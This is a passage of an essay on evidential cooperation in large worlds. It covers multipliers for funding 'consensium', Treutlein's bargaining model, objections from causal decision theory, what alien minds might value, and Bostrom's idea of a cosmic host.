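| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% | 100 |
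| 1 in 100 | 100% | 1% | 2 |

The multiplier depends on how much more closely the owner's choice correlates with the choices of people who have the same private tastes than with other people's. In the third row, the strength of the correlation makes no difference. If it were 50% with everybody, the multiplier would still be 100, because both halves of the ratio would rise by the same proportion.

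Some people have private tastes that no one else shares. For example, someone who wants only their own personal consumption gets nothing from a copy's consumption, so the denominator of the ratio is 1. Forethought thinks the multiplier could then be enormous even if correlations are weak, and suggests that each dollar moved from self-sims might correspond to more than 10<sup>30</sup> dollars of consensium.

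Free-riding stops being attractive because an owner who does it should expect others to do it too. The owner would still do best by choosing self-sims while everyone else makes consensium, but choosing self-sims is evidence against that outcome. The same reasoning applies to owners who might alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium. Oesterheld points out, about a similar trick, that an agent who modifies itself to avoid cooperating should expect the agents it correlates with to do the same. Agents who don't correlate with anyone can still benefit without contributing, but their number doesn't affect the owner's decision.

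A sole ruler can gain as much as a crowd. In Forethought's model of a $100 trillion economy, the ruler bought no consensium, because a dollar of it added only 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to their utility. Suppose that a trillion equally rich rulers exist elsewhere, that none is a copy of this one, and that the correlation with each is 1%. A dollar spent on consensium is now news of ten billion dollars, and adds

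10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01 × 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05.

That is twice the value of a dollar of self-sims and the same value that matching achieved among ten billion people. The ruler should keep $100 for basics and spend the rest on consensium.

Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), how much consensium gets made depends less on how people divide power on Earth and more on what the powerful believe about rational choice. If 30% of a million owners accept evidential reasoning, perhaps 30% of the galaxies go to consensium. If a single ruler has a 30% chance of accepting it, the expected amount is the same, but the most likely result is that no galaxies go to consensium.

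An owner must also care at least a little about places they can never affect or observe. If the owner in the first example gave unreachable galaxies only a thousandth of the usual weight, consensium would still be worth about 10,000 and self-sims about 1,100. But someone who accepts MacAskill's Saturation View, on which near-copies of a good add less and less, may see little added value in millions of distant galaxies containing the same thing.

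### When distant agents want different things

Cooperation can also take the form of a compromise between rival goods. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats it as a bargain among agents who cannot communicate. Each has a "type", which covers both what they value and what they are able to do. For one of *n* agents, of type *t*, the expected value of a plan is

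*u*<sub>*t*,*t*</sub> + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*<sub>*t*′,*t*</sub>.

The first term is what the agent produces for itself. In the second, *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability the agent assigns to any other agent being of type *t*′, and *u*<sub>*t*′,*t*</sub> is what an agent of that type produces for the original agent. The sum covers all types, including the agent's own. When *n* is very large, nearly everything the agent gets comes from other agents.

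This formula gives a simple rule for hybrids. Suppose distant agents want either hedonium or flourishing civilisations, and a hybrid is a fraction *h* as good as each side's ideal. If a hedonist believes that a share *p* of agents are hedonists, switching everyone to the hybrid gains *h* from each of the others and loses 1 − *h* from each hedonist. The hedonist should agree if

(1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × (1 − *h*),

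which simplifies to *p* < *h*. With a hybrid 80% as good as the ideal, hedonists should cooperate unless they think they make up at least 80% of the population. If both sides have the same beliefs about the numbers, they can both gain only if *h* is above one half. Flourishing societies that produce a fifth of hedonium's pleasure don't come close to that for a hedonist, so a large universe doesn't make these two goods easier to blend.

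The gains from cooperation shrink quickly as agents become more doubtful that the other side exists. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types divide their resources between their own good and the other's, and the value of each good grows with the square root of the resources spent on it. If each type thinks that half of all agents belong to the other, the best compromise raises its expected value by 41%. If each puts the other's share at a quarter, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is 0.6%. An agent that is certain everyone is of its own type expects no gain.

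Consensium needs less guesswork, because an owner doesn't have to work out what strangers privately want. Oesterheld argues on similar grounds for moving resources from idiosyncratic concerns to shared ones such as justice, welfare and freedom, but acknowledges that people may want their private goods satisfied up to some level first, and that anyone with only private concerns would lose. Many private concerns also have opponents, so funding one may please some distant agents and annoy as many others.

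Treutlein shows that a compromise can still be unstable because some group of agents could do better by leaving it. ECL deters an individual who hopes to be the only defector, but it doesn't deter a group that would gain even if all its members defected. Hedonists across the universe are such a group, so those who had a reason to leave a common pool for flourishing have the same reason here.

### Three ways the argument could fail

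Causal decision theorists accept that one owner's choice may be evidence about another's, but deny that this is a reason to make that choice, since it has no effect on what the distant owners do. The best-known test of this disagreement is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box containing $1,000. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only that one, but people who take one usually leave richer. Oesterheld reports that about 30% of philosophers in an earlier survey by Bourget and Chalmers favoured taking both and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

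A common complaint against evidential reasoning involves a gene that causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a disease. Giving up gum would be evidence that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't make you healthier. Oesterheld replies that the gene works through an ordinary craving, so giving up gum because you reasoned about a study may give you no evidence about your genes. This is a good reply, but it narrows ECL, since an owner who makes consensium because of an argument about distant agents gets evidence mainly about agents who have considered a similar argument.

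Causal decision theorists can accept part of the conclusion. If they knew that somebody would copy them tomorrow and make the copies play Hofstadter's game, they would have reason to commit to C today, because that would cause the copies to choose C. But distant owners who already exist are not copies of anyone here, so committing now would not affect them.

The correlations might also exist only between near-copies, who would share most of their values and have little need to trade. Oesterheld doubts this, because very different minds can use the same decision theory. He also doesn't expect many agents to do the opposite of what we do. Large groups can't consist mostly of opposites, because if B always does the opposite of A, and C the opposite of B, then A and C agree. These arguments make some positive correlation plausible, but nobody has measured one between a human and an alien, and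 the result in the table above depended on whether it was 1% or 0.001%.

The last difficulty is that agents who decide alike may also want the same private things. Oesterheld answers with a game in which sadists play for time to torture a victim. Sadists who think alike should also cooperate to get more of that time, so a way of deciding doesn't commit anyone to particular values. Oesterheld allows that ways of deciding and values may still go together in practice. Forethought reports that the team behind its 2026 paper disagrees about how tightly they are linked, and therefore about the size of the multiplier. This disagreement matters more than the number of agents in the universe, because a trillion times as many agents would leave the ratio unchanged if the same proportion shared the owner's tastes.

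### What very different minds might all value

Cooperating with aliens would favour goods that appeal to more kinds of mind than human-like societies do. Forethought thinks producing such goods is more likely to be the morally correct use of resources.

Pleasure is an obvious candidate for a value that agents elsewhere might share. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom 2022) compares the conscious self to a village elder who governs only while the tribe trusts him. The tribe stands for the mind's other processes, which reward and punish the self's decisions with pleasure and pain. A self that always ignored these signals would eventually lose control, so most selves learn to give them weight. Communities of such selves tend to develop moral norms that also give weight to pleasure and pain. If minds commonly evolve this way, concern for pleasure and suffering could be widespread.

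However, the norms are suited to the agents who help make them. Hedonium takes no part in making norms, and wanting to feel good oneself is very different from wanting a distant galaxy to be full of bliss. Bostrom mentions two ways to extend the concern to outsiders, a general rule that everyone's welfare counts and a compassion that even unfamiliar creatures can arouse. Both exist among humans. Aliens may also have signals that serve the same function as pleasure but feel nothing like it.

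Some evidence for flourishing comes from research by Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, which Oesterheld cites. They asked people to imagine how changes such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change would affect society in 2050. People tended to support a change if they thought it would make future people more caring and moral. Their expectations about competence, crime or economic development mattered much less. A flourishing civilisation has people who can be kind to one another, while hedonium may not. But the respondents may have treated kindness as a sign of welfare, and findings from one species may not apply to agents elsewhere. Oesterheld adds that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist would describe a caring society quite differently.

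How much such differences matter depends on how alien values are distributed. A society designed by guesswork will probably please nobody if those values form small, isolated clusters, but if they occupy one broad region, a design that misses its target will still please somebody with similar values. Oesterheld thinks human values may vary more continuously than our major religions and nations suggest, since other histories would have combined the same ideas differently. Hedonium requires getting only pleasure right, provided other minds mean the same thing by the word.

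Survival and knowledge, the useful things that MacAskill worried civilisations everywhere might prize, could be more popular than either. Usefulness alone doesn't make something a consensus good. An alien who wants knowledge only to build better ships has no reason to want a galaxy of libraries it will never visit. But in what Bostrom calls "intrinsification", people who pursue something as a means to a reward come to value it for its own sake. If that happens often, useful things could win. The figures below are invented, and multiplying the first two columns gives the expected benefit to our owner when everyone's choices correlate equally:

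| Use of a galaxy | Share of minds that value it for its own sake | Value to our owner | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like flourishing | 1% | 3 | 0.03 |
| Pleasure | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stores of knowledge | 90% | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The owner should fund the libraries, even though they are the owner's last choice of the three. An owner who placed no value on unread knowledge would fund pleasure instead. The danger is therefore greatest for civilisations that have come to value their tools for their own sake.

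### The cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that there may already be an answer to what the universe's inhabitants want, and that we should respect it. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) argues that such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. The universe may be infinite or contain many parts like ours, we may live in a simulation run by someone else, or there may be a god. The host's members might converge on the same values as they matured, or keep different values and coordinate by predicting one another's choices, as in ECL.

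One of Bostrom's guesses about cosmic norms is that we should secure resources and later place them under the control of those norms. He allows that the norms might let each civilisation keep a portion for its own idiosyncratic purposes. A civilisation that owned galaxies would then hold most of them in trust. Bostrom also wants any superintelligent AI we build to be a "good cosmic citizen" that respects cosmic norms, partly because it could work them out better than we can.

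The host's wishes would depend on how it weights its members' preferences. Bostrom lists possible rules, including one vote per person, per civilisation, or per joule of free energy. An energy rule would favour the civilisations that expanded fastest, while one vote per person would favour those that made the most minds. He thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever rule seems fairest to us.

The host may also be less united, or less interested in us, than this advice requires. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, lie dormant until the universe cools, or not care what happens elsewhere. Those with preferences about our galaxies could then be an unrepresentative minority. And if a powerful civilisation imposed its wishes on weaker ones, its power would give them a prudential reason to obey, but not a moral one.

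One of Bostrom's three kinds of moral reason for deference is courtesy. If everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you could close it by force. Courtesy gives some reason to defer to neighbours, but less reason to defer over galaxies whose contents nobody in the host will ever encounter. Another reason is that morality may partly consist of cosmic norms, perhaps in an idealised form. Wide agreement would then help to make something good, and it would make no sense to ask whether the whole host might be mistaken. A realist who thinks pleasure is good regardless of who values it will reject this.

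The remaining reason is that the host may know better. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's wishes, Bostrom asks why our species should be more reliable at finding them than minds that surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge. Agreement among such minds would be evidence, but its strength depends on why they agree. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that knowledge is good in itself. If there is a 90% chance that almost all civilisations would value it if it were good, and an 80% chance that they would value it even if it weren't, because it is useful, their agreement should raise our confidence only to 53%. Agreement that pleasure is good would be similarly weak evidence if minds value pleasure because reward shaped them.

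Agreement on something that brought its supporters no advantage would be much stronger evidence. Suppose we start out 50% confident that it is correct to care about powerless strangers, and we think there is a 30% chance that most civilisations would do so if it is correct and a 3% chance if it is not. Learning that most civilisations do care should then raise our confidence to 91%. This resembles Singer and de Lazari-Radek's argument that evolution cannot easily explain universal benevolence. Such agreement would support concern for other minds, but it would not settle whether they need pleasure alone or a fuller life.

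We have no direct evidence of what other civilisations value, because we have never encountered one. We can only predict their values from what we know about evolution, reward and ourselves, and these predictions cannot add support to the assumptions behind them. Bostrom accepts that our own moral thinking may be our only access to the cosmic host's opinions. He still thinks it is useful to imagine how a dispute would look to someone with a different evolutionary history, and he suggests keeping resources uncommitted until we can hear from the host directly or come closer to knowing as much as it does.
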